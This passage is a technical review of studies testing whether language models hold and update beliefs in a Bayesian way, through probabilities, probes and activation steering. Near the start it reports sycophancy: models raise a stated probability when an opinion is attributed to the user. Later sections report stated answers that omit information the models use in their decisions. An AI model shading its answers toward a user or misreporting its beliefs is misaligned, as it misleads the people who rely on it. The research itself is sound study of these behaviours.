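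Atwell and colleagues designed the test to study sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users. They added an opinion to the prompt and attributed it either to a named third person or to the user. With the 3-billion-weight Llama, attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third person raised the stated probability by enough to turn 63% into 76%. With GPT-4o mini, the increase was enough to turn 63% into 65%. Some shift could be reasonable, since a user may know more than a stranger, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the user did.

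### Probabilities taken from tokens

Asking a model to state probabilities tests its use of probability language as well as its beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. It tests only models without chat training.

In one example, the prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The posterior is the same probability when the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" comes first. For the likelihood, the favourite author comes first and the researchers measure the probability of "social observers". They repeated this for Shakespeare and other authors, and compared two quantities for each pair c₁ and c₂ and each piece of evidence x:

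expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

For a coherent reasoner, the observed update equals the expected update. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, calculated here over 6,460 comparisons from ten categories such as novelists and schools of philosophy. The table lists a small and a large model from each family. The slope is for the line that predicts the observed update from the expected one.

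| Family | Weights (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.0 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 64% / 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.3 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.8 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 74% / 76% |

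Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of updates. The best slope in the table, 0.48, means that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would on average raise a 30% prior only to about 46%. Imran and colleagues couldn't explain the low slopes, but found they were lowest where the evidence was least probable. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also lower the slopes, so the models may not underreact as much as the slopes suggest.

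Imran and colleagues used a correlation instead of a measure of error because a model can have low error by being vague. A model that gives every token the same probability, for example, has expected and observed updates of zero, and therefore no error. This choice of measure may partly explain why Imran and colleagues found a clear effect of model size and Atwell and colleagues didn't, although the two studies also used different models and obtained the probabilities differently.

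A language model can fail this test, unlike the whole-document version of Bayes' rule. The likelihood comes from text that names the author first, and the posterior from text that names the author last. The two updates match only if swapping the sentences leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the Austen and Shakespeare versions unchanged. The coefficient therefore partly measures sensitivity to sentence order, and even a perfect model of English might not score 1. Imran and colleagues leave measuring the coefficient for untrained networks to future work, so the table lacks a null control.

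### Separate conversations and written reasoning

The models in these studies are small by current standards. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer ones, starting with the even more basic requirement that a model's probabilities be coherent, or consistent with one another. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, a bettor can sell it a bet on each that pays $1, collect $1.10 in total, and never pay out more than $1. Across 30 sets of forecasting questions, almost every model broke each of the rules tested more than half the time when the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations. When they asked them in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one set.

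Within one conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can adjust its next answer to fit them. The improvement therefore shows that these models can apply the rules of probability, but not that they had a stable belief before the first question.

Filbry and colleagues then had models play Twenty Questions about animals. As the answers came in, each model rated how well every animal on its list fitted all the answers so far. The researchers compared the resulting distribution with a reference, which they computed by multiplying the model's own likelihoods for the separate answers. Without written reasoning, all five models diverged widely from the reference after a few questions. With written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with it for up to ten questions. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) had used a similar reference for four fixed hypotheses in *LLMs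 are not (consistently) Bayesian*.

Reasoning helped even more in an invented problem about classifying proteins, where the prompt supplied the prior and all the likelihoods. The models wrote out Bayes' rule and got nearly exact answers. A model can do this without having held any posterior in its activations beforehand, so the failures without written reasoning are more relevant to what a network computes as it reads.

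### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, dispensed with likelihoods altogether. Under the martingale property, a belief's starting value shouldn't predict how it will change. They tested this with the regression

b(later) − b(earlier) = β₀ + β₁ × b(earlier) + error

The score is the slope β₁. If it is 0.10 and beliefs that start at 0.5 do not change on average, then beliefs that start at 0.8 rise to an average of 0.83, and beliefs that start at 0.2 fall to an average of 0.17. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

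The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three open-ended domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o then rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models.

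With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and system prompt had positive scores, and 48 of those were significantly above zero. The scores averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. In debates about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

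In step-by-step reasoning, the model generates all the text between the earlier belief and the later one. As with the generated coin tosses of Falck and colleagues, a coherent forecaster's belief shouldn't change on average. A reliable non-zero slope is therefore evidence that the ratings aren't successive probabilities of one ideal Bayesian reasoner.

A nonzero score isn't evidence that the reasoning was bad. Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on half of its questions and at 0.3 on the other half, and the answer is yes for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The model reasons flawlessly, so it always ends at 1 when the answer is yes and at 0 when it is no. Its average belief moves from 0.7 to 0.8 in the first group and from 0.3 to 0.2 in the second, which gives a score of 0.5. Its only fault is that the probabilities it first stated were too cautious. He et al. did find that scores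 further from zero were associated with less accurate forecasts, but they compared combinations of model, prompt and method, which differ in other ways too. They found no such association for the paper decisions.

Using a judge adds another uncertainty. Random errors in the earlier ratings would push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores. But a judge that wrongly rates a longer one-sided argument as more confident would push the slope up.

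A slope of zero wouldn't show that a model updates by Bayes' rule either. The score leaves out the intercept β₀, so a model that adds 0.1 to every belief has a slope of zero even though it violates the martingale property.

### Models trained to imitate a Bayesian

The studies described so far compare only what models state or the probabilities they assign to text. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the parts of Bayes' rule in model activations, using Qiu and colleagues' flight-recommendation task. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a hidden weight between −1 and 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. The assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the user chose. An exact Bayesian program can keep a posterior over the weights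 and recommend the flight with the highest expected total.

Qiu and colleagues had fine-tuned two copies of the same language model, mainly Gemma 2 9B. BayesLM was trained on the exact program's recommendations, and OracleLM on the user's actual choices. Even in the last round, the program recommends the user's actual choice only 81% of the time, so OracleLM's training included answers that nobody could have inferred from the conversation. BayesLM agreed with the program in 84% of test cases and OracleLM in 69%. The original model's rate was close to the one third expected from guessing.

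Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the program's prior for the last round, its posterior, the latest change in its beliefs, and its policy (the probability of recommending each flight). They used the change in beliefs as a stand-in for the likelihood. In the table, a perfect match would have a divergence of zero.

| Decoded quantity | Measure | BayesLM | OracleLM |
|---|---|---|---|
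| Prior | divergence from the program | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Posterior | divergence from the program | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood (change in belief) | correlation with the program | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Policy | same top flight as the program | 87% | 71% |

Treating all values of a weight as equally likely gives a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77 for the prior, depending on the feature. Probes on the original model did little better, even though that model reads the same conversations. This is a strong control, because it shows that the probes can't be doing all the inference themselves.

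BayesLM's choice probabilities were no closer to the program's when its decoded prior was more accurate. A regression on model type and the error in the decoded prior explained only 2% of the variation in the error of the choice probabilities. Replacing the decoded prior with the decoded policy raised this to 46%.

Editing the activations gave better evidence that BayesLM uses its beliefs. The researchers replaced part of the activations with an average from cases where the program assigned a high probability to the user liking or disliking a feature. They gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same, so a model whose recommendation never changed would score 50%. BayesLM scored 77%, while OracleLM stayed near 50%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The edit had to cover eight layers and 33 token positions, which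 suggests that the belief is spread across them. The edit worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B and hardly at all in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though probes could decode the prior in both.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also put the decoded beliefs into the program's formula for choosing a flight. For BayesLM, this raised agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%, so the model already used nearly all the information the probes could find. For OracleLM, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its activations contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

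### Checks that survive without a reference posterior

All these results depend on a correct posterior that Qiu and colleagues built into the task. The probes learned to predict the program's beliefs, so without the program they would have no training target.

The probes also don't allow the check from the negotiation example, in which a model's own prior and likelihood should determine its posterior. The researchers never decoded a separate likelihood to combine with the prior, because their stand-in for the likelihood is a difference between two beliefs. BayesLM's decoded beliefs resemble the correct ones, but the study doesn't establish whether they are coherent with one another.

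The test of evidence order would still work without a known posterior. The order shouldn't matter to a Bayesian because the user's preferences are fixed. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds and found no significant change in accuracy. An investigator could instead check whether each recommendation stayed the same after shuffling, which is a stricter test than equal accuracy.

Part of the intervention could also be used when the posterior is unknown. An investigator could find the activations for "prefers cheap flights" using conversations in which users state that preference outright. Injecting those activations should make the model recommend cheaper flights. The investigator could test only the direction of the change, because its correct size depends on the unknown posterior.

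A probe can also learn from the true values of a hidden variable instead of from a calculated posterior. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) did this for games in which Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B had to infer hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy or secret card. This approach needs labels, which natural text rarely has, but it doesn't require the correct posterior for each case. However, the probe supplies the probabilities. If a certain activation goes with a strong card 70% of the time in the training data, the probe will output 70% whether or not the network treats a strong card as 70% likely.

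### Stated beliefs and the beliefs behind choices

Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models to state the same hidden facts in words. The probes were more accurate than these answers in four of the five comparisons. The probes had the advantage of training on hundreds of labelled games, but a similar predictor trained on the raw game records was near chance for two of the harder targets. The models had therefore computed useful information that was missing from their answers.

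The researchers then applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to both the stated and the decoded beliefs. In early rounds, changes in the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than changes in the stated beliefs. By the tenth round of a simple repeated game, the coefficient for decoded beliefs had dropped to less than half its initial value. In Llama, the decoded updates were about the right size at first and later became too small. Probe errors could account for some of this decline, because they affect every measured update.

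A model whose stated answers fail a coherence test may have more coherent beliefs in its activations, or the reverse. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) distinguished models' stated answers from their "revealed beliefs". Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a way to look for such a gap using only outputs. They described a patient to a model, asked for the probability of a disease, and asked for a decision about the same patient in a separate conversation.

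Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each patient in a large group but decides to treat only some of them. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the disease, the treated patients should have it no more often than the others. If they have it more often, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of the stated probability. The test requires the true diagnoses, but not the correct posterior or any assumption about how the model weighs the harms and benefits of treatment. Yamin and colleagues found that models left out such information in their clinical tasks, though the strongest models left out little.

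Models don't always make full use of their beliefs when making decisions either. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move given each model's decoded belief about its opponent, and found that playing it would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. When they steered the decoded belief towards a different opponent, the models' play moved closer to what it would have been against that opponent in only about 70% of trials (chance is 50%).

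## Beliefs about number sequences and about stories in Llama models

In two linked 2026 studies, Goodfire, a company that researches the internal workings of AI models, looked for beliefs in Meta's Llama models as they read text. The first study used a list of random numbers, so the investigators knew exactly what produced the text. The second used a short story, for which the correct posterior is unknown, so the investigators used the model's own answers to questions about the story instead.

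### Numbers from a bell curve

Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model without chat training, long lists of numbers such as "512,437,655," with no instructions. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and rounded them to whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model has a single token for each of these, so its next-token probabilities after a comma give the probability of each possible next number. These probabilities start out nearly uniform and closely match the true distribution after about 100 numbers.

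The researchers then collected residual-stream vectors for means from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with μ fixed at 500. In the leading principal components, each set of vectors lay along a smooth curve, and the two curves were roughly at right angles. Other Llama models and models from two other families, LFM and OLMo, gave similar curves.

At each layer they also trained a linear probe to identify which of nine means, spaced 50 apart, had produced the list. Accuracy on new data rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last, while guessing would give 0.11. The token at the probed position is always a comma, so the information must have come from earlier positions through attention. One attention step may be enough, because it can average the vectors of the earlier numbers. An estimate of the mean with a typical error of 17 would give an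 accuracy of about 0.87, as in the first layer. The plain average of 100 numbers has a typical error of 10 and would give 0.99.

A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only on nearby values, so no single direction in the residual stream represents "higher mean" over the whole range.

### A sudden change of source

In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers came from a distribution with mean 300 and the rest from one with mean 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. The mean of the model's prediction moved quickly to 700, but the prediction's standard deviation jumped and took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

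Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that one unchanging normal distribution produced all the numbers. After n₁ numbers from the first source and n₂ from the second, with t = n₁ + n₂, that observer's prediction has approximately

mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂) / t

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² × n₁n₂ / t²)

This observer would need 39,000 numbers from the new source to raise its mean to 690. The model adapted far faster, and the researchers concluded that it doesn't behave like an ideal Bayesian observer "under standard assumptions".

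The problem is the assumption that the source never changes, which a Bayesian needn't make. Suppose an observer expects a change about once in 1,000 numbers, knows that σ is 100, and considers every new mean from 0 to 999 equally likely. Two numbers near 700 would then give odds of over 1,000 to one that the source had changed. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, proved that a transformer can approximate such an observer, who averages over all possible times of the change. They also trained small transformers on regression problems with one change point, and the networks' errors closely tracked the ideal observer's.

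Allowing for change explains why the mean adjusts quickly but not why the standard deviation adjusts slowly. After ten numbers from the new source, the observer just described would predict with a standard deviation of only 105. An observer who also had to relearn σ would need a few dozen numbers to get that close. Llama took about 150 numbers, if the 300 tokens include the commas.

A much simpler process reproduces both speeds. It predicts from a weighted collection of past numbers and cuts their weights by 5% whenever a new number arrives.

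| Numbers since the switch | Unchanging source: mean | Unchanging source: standard deviation | Forgetful forecaster: mean | Forgetful forecaster: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | 308 | 114 | 557 | 216 |
| 60 | 323 | 136 | 682 | 131 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 | 698 | 105 |

After 60 numbers the forgetful forecaster's mean has covered 95% of the distance, but its standard deviation is still 31% too high, because a few leftover numbers near 300 add a lot of variance. The slow recovery therefore doesn't require a separate belief about σ or any belief about whether the source has changed.

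A longer experiment provides evidence against pure forgetting. When the source alternated between means of 300 and 700 in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, the model adjusted faster at later switches than at early ones. The forgetful forecaster would react the same way every time. A Bayesian would speed up if it learned how often the source changes or remembered the two earlier sources. A network that finds an earlier stretch of similar numbers and copies what followed might also speed up, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

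### A posterior or a point estimate

Sarfati and colleagues describe the curves as posteriors over μ and σ. But a reasoner can also predict from a point estimate, a single best guess for each parameter with no record of its uncertainty. *In-Context Parametric Inference* (2025) compares averaging predictions over the posterior with predicting from the best guess as if it were certain.

For these number lists the two are almost impossible to tell apart. If σ is known to be 100 and all means are equally likely beforehand, the posterior for μ after n numbers has a standard deviation of 100/√n. The uncertainty about μ adds to the ordinary scatter of the numbers, so the posterior predictive has a standard deviation of

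√(100² + 100²/n)

| Numbers seen | Uncertainty about the mean | Standard deviation of the Bayesian prediction | Extra loss from using a point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 141.4 | 0.22 bits |
| 4 | 50 | 111.8 | 0.019 bits |
| 10 | 32 | 104.9 | 0.0034 bits |
| 100 | 10 | 100.5 | 0.00004 bits |

After 100 numbers, which is about when the model's prediction settles, a reasoner whose uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of 10 predicts the next number with a standard deviation of 100.5, compared with 100 for a reasoner who is certain of the mean. The model's output would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percent to show this difference. Training would also have done almost nothing to make the model track that uncertainty in long lists, since tracking it lowers the prediction loss by only 0.00004 bits per number.

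The curve for σ does not fill this gap, because σ is the scatter of the source and not uncertainty about it. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) has the same limitation. It trained probes on Llama-2-7B to recover the mean, median and quantiles of the model's own predictions for the next value in a series. The probes recovered the spread well, which shows that the model encodes its predictive uncertainty before it produces any digits. The result does not show how much of that uncertainty comes from doubt about the source.

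Even a measured value of 100.5 wouldn't settle the question. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, found that Llama-2's predictions on tasks like this one closely resemble kernel density estimates. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every number seen so far and adds the bumps up. By adjusting only the bump's width and shape, the researchers could imitate the model's predictions at each length of list. Such a forecaster has no parameters μ and σ, but its predictions are also wider than the data. Bumps with a standard deviation of 10 would increase a standard deviation of 100 to the same 100.5.

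Another advantage of the kernel account is that Llama-2 also learned flat distributions and irregular, randomly generated ones, which a reasoner whose only hypotheses were normal distributions could not have done. However, Sarfati and colleagues point out that after 100 draws the model's prediction already looks like a bell curve, while the draws themselves don't yet. They take this as a prior in favour of normal distributions, but wide kernels would smooth the data into a similar shape. Liu and colleagues, though, had to refit the kernel's width and shape at every sequence length, so their account describes the predictions more than it explains them.

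The two kinds of forecaster differ on short lists, and Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 on short lists in a related problem. The model read pairs of numbers x and y related by a noisy straight line, then predicted y for a new x. A Bayesian is less certain about y when the new x is far from those already seen, while a forecaster that uses only its best-fitting line is equally certain at every x. After four pairs, the 7-billion-weight model's predictions were 0.77 bits from the Bayesian's and 1.43 bits from the line-fitter's. After 16 pairs, the distances were 0.47 and 0.63 bits.

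Any forecaster with vague predictions would be closer to the Bayesian in this comparison, and 0.77 bits is a large distance. The better evidence is that the variance of the model's predictions correlated with the Bayesian variance across values of x, at 0.57 to 0.83 in the settings tested. Vagueness alone wouldn't produce that pattern, but a kernel method might, since it also has less information far from the data.

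One could also measure uncertainty by how far a new number moves a belief. If the source doesn't change, a Bayesian who has seen n numbers shifts the estimated mean by 1/(n + 1) of the gap between the next number and that estimate. A number 110 above the estimated mean should therefore raise it by 10 after ten numbers, but by only about 1 after 100. Running this test on Llama with short lists would show whether the model represents its uncertainty as well as an estimate. So far, *The Shape of Beliefs* is good evidence that the model encodes the mean and spread of its prediction in an orderly way, but weak evidence that it encodes its uncertainty about either.

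### Straight and curved steering

The researchers also tried to steer the model's estimate from 300 to 500. The usual method adds part of the difference between the average vectors for 700 and 300, which moves the activations along a straight line. This raised the prediction's mean to 500, but it also raised the standard deviation well above 100. Moving the activations along a curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. A third method, based on the probe directions, also kept it steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

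Sarfati and colleagues think the straight line fails because it leaves the region where the model's natural activations lie, and they conclude that linear directions are often an inadequate description of beliefs. The results also fit a different linear account. In the Mess3 networks, the midpoint between two belief vectors represents an even mixture of the two beliefs. If the same holds here, the midpoint between "the mean is 300" and "the mean is 700" would predict numbers with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. This account would also explain the curvature. If certainty about each possible mean lies near its own corner of a simplex, a path that passes through the corners in order has to bend.

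The shape of the steered prediction could help decide between these readings, because a mixture should have two peaks, at 300 and 700. A sister study, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), provides indirect evidence. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line between two days made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, much as expected from a mixture. But near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single answer of the right kind, which a mixture of two confident answers wouldn't produce. Steering along the fitted curve moved the answer through the days in order.

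Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output distributions. When they measured activation distances along the curves, the correlations were 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line activation distances, the correlations fell to 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36. The activations came from layer 28 of 32, where one would expect them to resemble the output. As with RRXOR, evidence of a posterior that goes beyond the next prediction would have to come from differences between the activation distances and the output distances.

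Sarfati and colleagues also added the shift in activations for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation, but the sums did not match the true average activations when both changed. The sums would have matched if the model held separate beliefs about μ and σ in the factored form that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found in small transformers.

### Rating a story after every sentence

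The second study replaced the numbers with fiction. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used short synthetic stories and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds a group of frightened creatures trapped in a cave, and frees them. After each sentence the researchers asked the model to rate the story so far, from 0 to 10, for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They took the probability P(i) that the model gave to each whole number i as its answer and computed

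rating = (1/10) × Σᵢ i × P(i), for i from 0 to 10

The result lies between 0 and 1. In the example, happiness drops when the boy falls, sadness rises when he finds the creatures, and both reverse at the end.

To see whether this information was present before anyone asked for it, the researchers gave the model the same stories without the questions. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sentence and trained linear probes to predict the ratings. At layer 9, the typical error on new stories was 0.09 for both the six emotions and a set of six genres. It was 0.11 for six arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic, which the researchers expected to have no common structure.

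Whether an error of 0.09 is small depends on how much the ratings vary. The probe leaves 9% of the variance unexplained if their standard deviation is 0.3, but 81% if it is 0.1. Probes for arbitrary concepts did about equally well, which suggests that probes can recover many properties of a story, whether or not those properties belong to a special space of beliefs. As with the topic probes, a baseline using the model's word vectors would show how well a probe can predict the ratings from individual words such as "scared". The activations also encode position in the story, so a probe could predict more happiness near the end if most of the stories end well.

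### The model's own answers as a proxy target

Using the model's answers as the target avoids LDA's main weakness, because the target reflects the model's own interpretation of "sad" instead of a simpler model's word counts.

The drawback is that the target and the probe's input come from the same network. The researchers trained the probes to reproduce the model's own answers, so the probes' accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the rating. This would be true even if the activations merely summarised the plot. The model might compute a rating only once it reads the question, while the probe learns its own way of computing it from 2,500 training stories. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a summary for general readers, is therefore too quick to conclude from the probes' accuracy that the model's answers can be trusted in this case to reflect its true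 beliefs.

Training a second probe on another model's ratings of the same stories would be a useful control. If it performed as well as the first, the probes would be detecting the content of the story rather than Llama's beliefs about it. The informative cases are the sentences that the two models rate differently.

There is also evidence that what models of this size say can differ from what they predict. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, gave models with 7 and 8 billion weights a series of labelled inputs that mostly followed a simple rule, with a few exceptions that hinted at a more complex one. The models' predictions of the next label shifted in response to the exceptions, but their decisions about whether to pay for a predictor that included the complex rule stayed the same regardless of which inputs and labels they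 had seen. These decisions depend on how a model weighs costs as well as on what it believes, which may explain the gap, but an investigator who had only the explicit answers would have missed the shift.

### Degree and probability

A larger problem is that the ratings aren't probabilities of anything hidden. The researchers asked how sad a story is, and Goodfire's summary refers to the "degree" of each emotion. Like a topic share, a rating of 0.3 is ambiguous. The model may be certain that the story is mildly sad, or it may assign a 30% chance that the story is as sad as possible and a 70% chance that it isn't sad at all. The posterior entropy is zero in the first case and 0.88 bits in the second. The probabilities P(i) would distinguish these cases, but the formula averages over them.

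The wording of the questions also varied. For genres, the model rated how much the story matched a theme. For the arbitrary concepts, which were the control set, it rated how likely the concept was to apply, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The control question was the closest to asking for a probability, so any difference between the control set and the others could come from the wording as well as the concepts.

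The ratings also do not track a fixed unknown. When the creatures escape, the story so far actually becomes happier, so the rating should change even for a reader who was never in doubt. The martingale property does not constrain such a quantity.

### Fifteen distances

Bigelow and colleagues' main claim is that the six emotions have the same layout in the model's answers and in its activations. They used UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, to make one two-dimensional map of the ratings and another of the activations. For each emotion, they took the sentences with the highest ratings and found their average position in each map. They then measured the distances between the averages in each map and correlated the two sets of distances.

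| Concepts | Correlation between the two sets of distances |
|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.92 |
| Genres | 0.89 |
| Arbitrary | 0.71 |

The distances between emotions in the map of the ratings also correlated at 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for pleasantness and intensity.

Bigelow and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all three correlations, but six concepts have only 15 distances between them, and these aren't independent, because moving one concept changes five of them. The usual remedy is to shuffle the names of the concepts in one map and see how often the correlation is at least as high as the original. Six names have 720 orders, so this test can't give a p-value below 1/720, or 0.0014. Even if the 15 distances were independent, a correlation of 0.71 would have a p-value of about 0.003. They may have counted each distance twice, or included the zero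 distance from each concept to itself, which would raise the correlations because those zeros are the same in any two maps.

The arbitrary concepts set a high baseline of 0.71 for the others. The difference between 0.92 and 0.71 has a p-value of about 0.09 if the distances are treated as independent, but they are dependent, so the evidence for a difference is even weaker. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the 0.71 to accidental links between the concepts, since stories with animals often have talking animals and therefore magic.

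The method probably contributes as well, because both maps use the same sentences to locate a concept. If many of the saddest sentences are also among the most fearful, the averages for sadness and fear will lie close together in both maps, whatever the second map represents. The emotions may share more sentences than the arbitrary concepts do. Removing the shared sentences, or using separate stories for the two maps, would test this.

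### Steering the ratings

The steering experiments don't depend on those 15 distances. Adding a probe's direction at one layer had almost no effect on the ratings, because the change faded within a few layers. Adding it across a span of seven layers did change the ratings, as did adding the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of stories at just one layer. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that later layers repair the change made by adding the probe's direction at a single layer. The probe may also have found a direction that correlates with sadness but isn't the one the network uses.

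Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering towards a concept generally had more effect on concepts near it in the map, with correlations of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. For the arbitrary concepts, the map didn't predict the side effects. This is better evidence of a difference between the sets than the correlations between maps, but it needs a correction. The p-value of 0.01 for genres fits 36 pairs of concepts rather than 30, which suggests that the calculation included each concept's effect on itself. Including those six pairs tends to strengthen the correlation, because their distance is zero and their effects are usually the largest.

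All these tests measured the model's rating, so they show that the steered directions influence how the model answers a question about sadness. If the model uses a belief about the story's mood to predict text, steering should also change how it continues the story.

### Why the researchers call it Bayesian

Bigelow and colleagues combine Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning as inference about latent concepts with the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's idea that concepts are regions of a space where distance measures similarity. A belief state is then a probability distribution over that space. Each sentence of a story is evidence that changes the belief state, so the story traces a path through the possible belief states. One reason to expect models to track belief states, according to the summary, is that predicting the next word of a story sometimes depends on understanding its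 whole arc.

These are reasons to adopt a framework, but the experiments don't test its Bayesian part. The researchers didn't compute a prior or a likelihood, or check whether a sentence moved a rating by the right amount. They say that modelling the updates directly is difficult because the strength of the evidence varies so much from text to text, and they leave open how their spaces relate to likelihoods and predictive distributions. They also note that they chose the three sets of concepts by hand and treated each concept as a property of the whole story instead of, say, one character. Sarfati and colleagues likewise limit their claims to numbers, and expect continuous quantities like μ to be harder to identify in language.

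Investigators could apply the coherence and martingale tests to stories by asking a different question after each sentence, such as how likely the story is to end happily.

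## The uncertainty axis reported in Pythia, Phi-2, Llama and other models

The story experiments used a model's own ratings in place of the unknown posterior, while Agarwal and colleagues tried to do without a target. Their small transformers had shown three geometric patterns while tracking a known posterior: nearly orthogonal keys, attention that sharpened with depth, and attention outputs that lay along a curve ordered by entropy. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), they looked for the same patterns in ordinary language models and treated the patterns as invariants of Bayesian inference.

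This strategy works only if the patterns are rare in networks that do no such inference. Most of the difficulties below come from that condition.

### Finding the axis

For each prompt, Agarwal and colleagues took the value vectors from the last layer's attention heads at the final token. They joined these into one vector v, standardised its coordinates, and found the principal components across all the prompts. The first principal component (PC1) gives a direction u, and the dot product v·u is the prompt's position along it. They compared that position with the model's predictive entropy for the next token. The procedure requires neither labels nor a correct posterior.

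They used one set of prompts that mixed mathematics, coding, philosophy and general knowledge, and another with mathematics only. They reasoned that a single domain should require a single kind of inference, so the value vectors should lie closer to a single line, as they had in the artificial tasks.

The table covers nine models, all from 2023 and 2024. Pythia is a family of research models from EleutherAI, and Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model trained on selected text. The second and third columns give the share of variance in the first two components. Attention entropy measures how widely the attention heads spread their weight, and the last column shows how much it falls from the first layer to the last.

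| Model | Variance, mixed prompts | Variance, mathematics only | Mean cosine between keys | Fall in attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.11–0.13 | 82% |
| Pythia-12B | about 19% | about 90% | 0.05–0.10 | uneven |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 0.034–0.051 | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 0.15–0.18 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | about 80% | 0.05–0.06 | 20–30% |
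| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% | 0.063–0.093 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.8% | 53.3% | 0.045–0.061 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 20.4% | 50.2% | 0.053–0.078 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% | 0.043 | 5% |

In seven of the nine models, restricting the prompts to mathematics clearly raised the share. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction also narrows the vocabulary and sentence structure, and that their design can't separate the two effects. Similar prompts would produce value vectors that vary in fewer ways whether or not the model infers anything.

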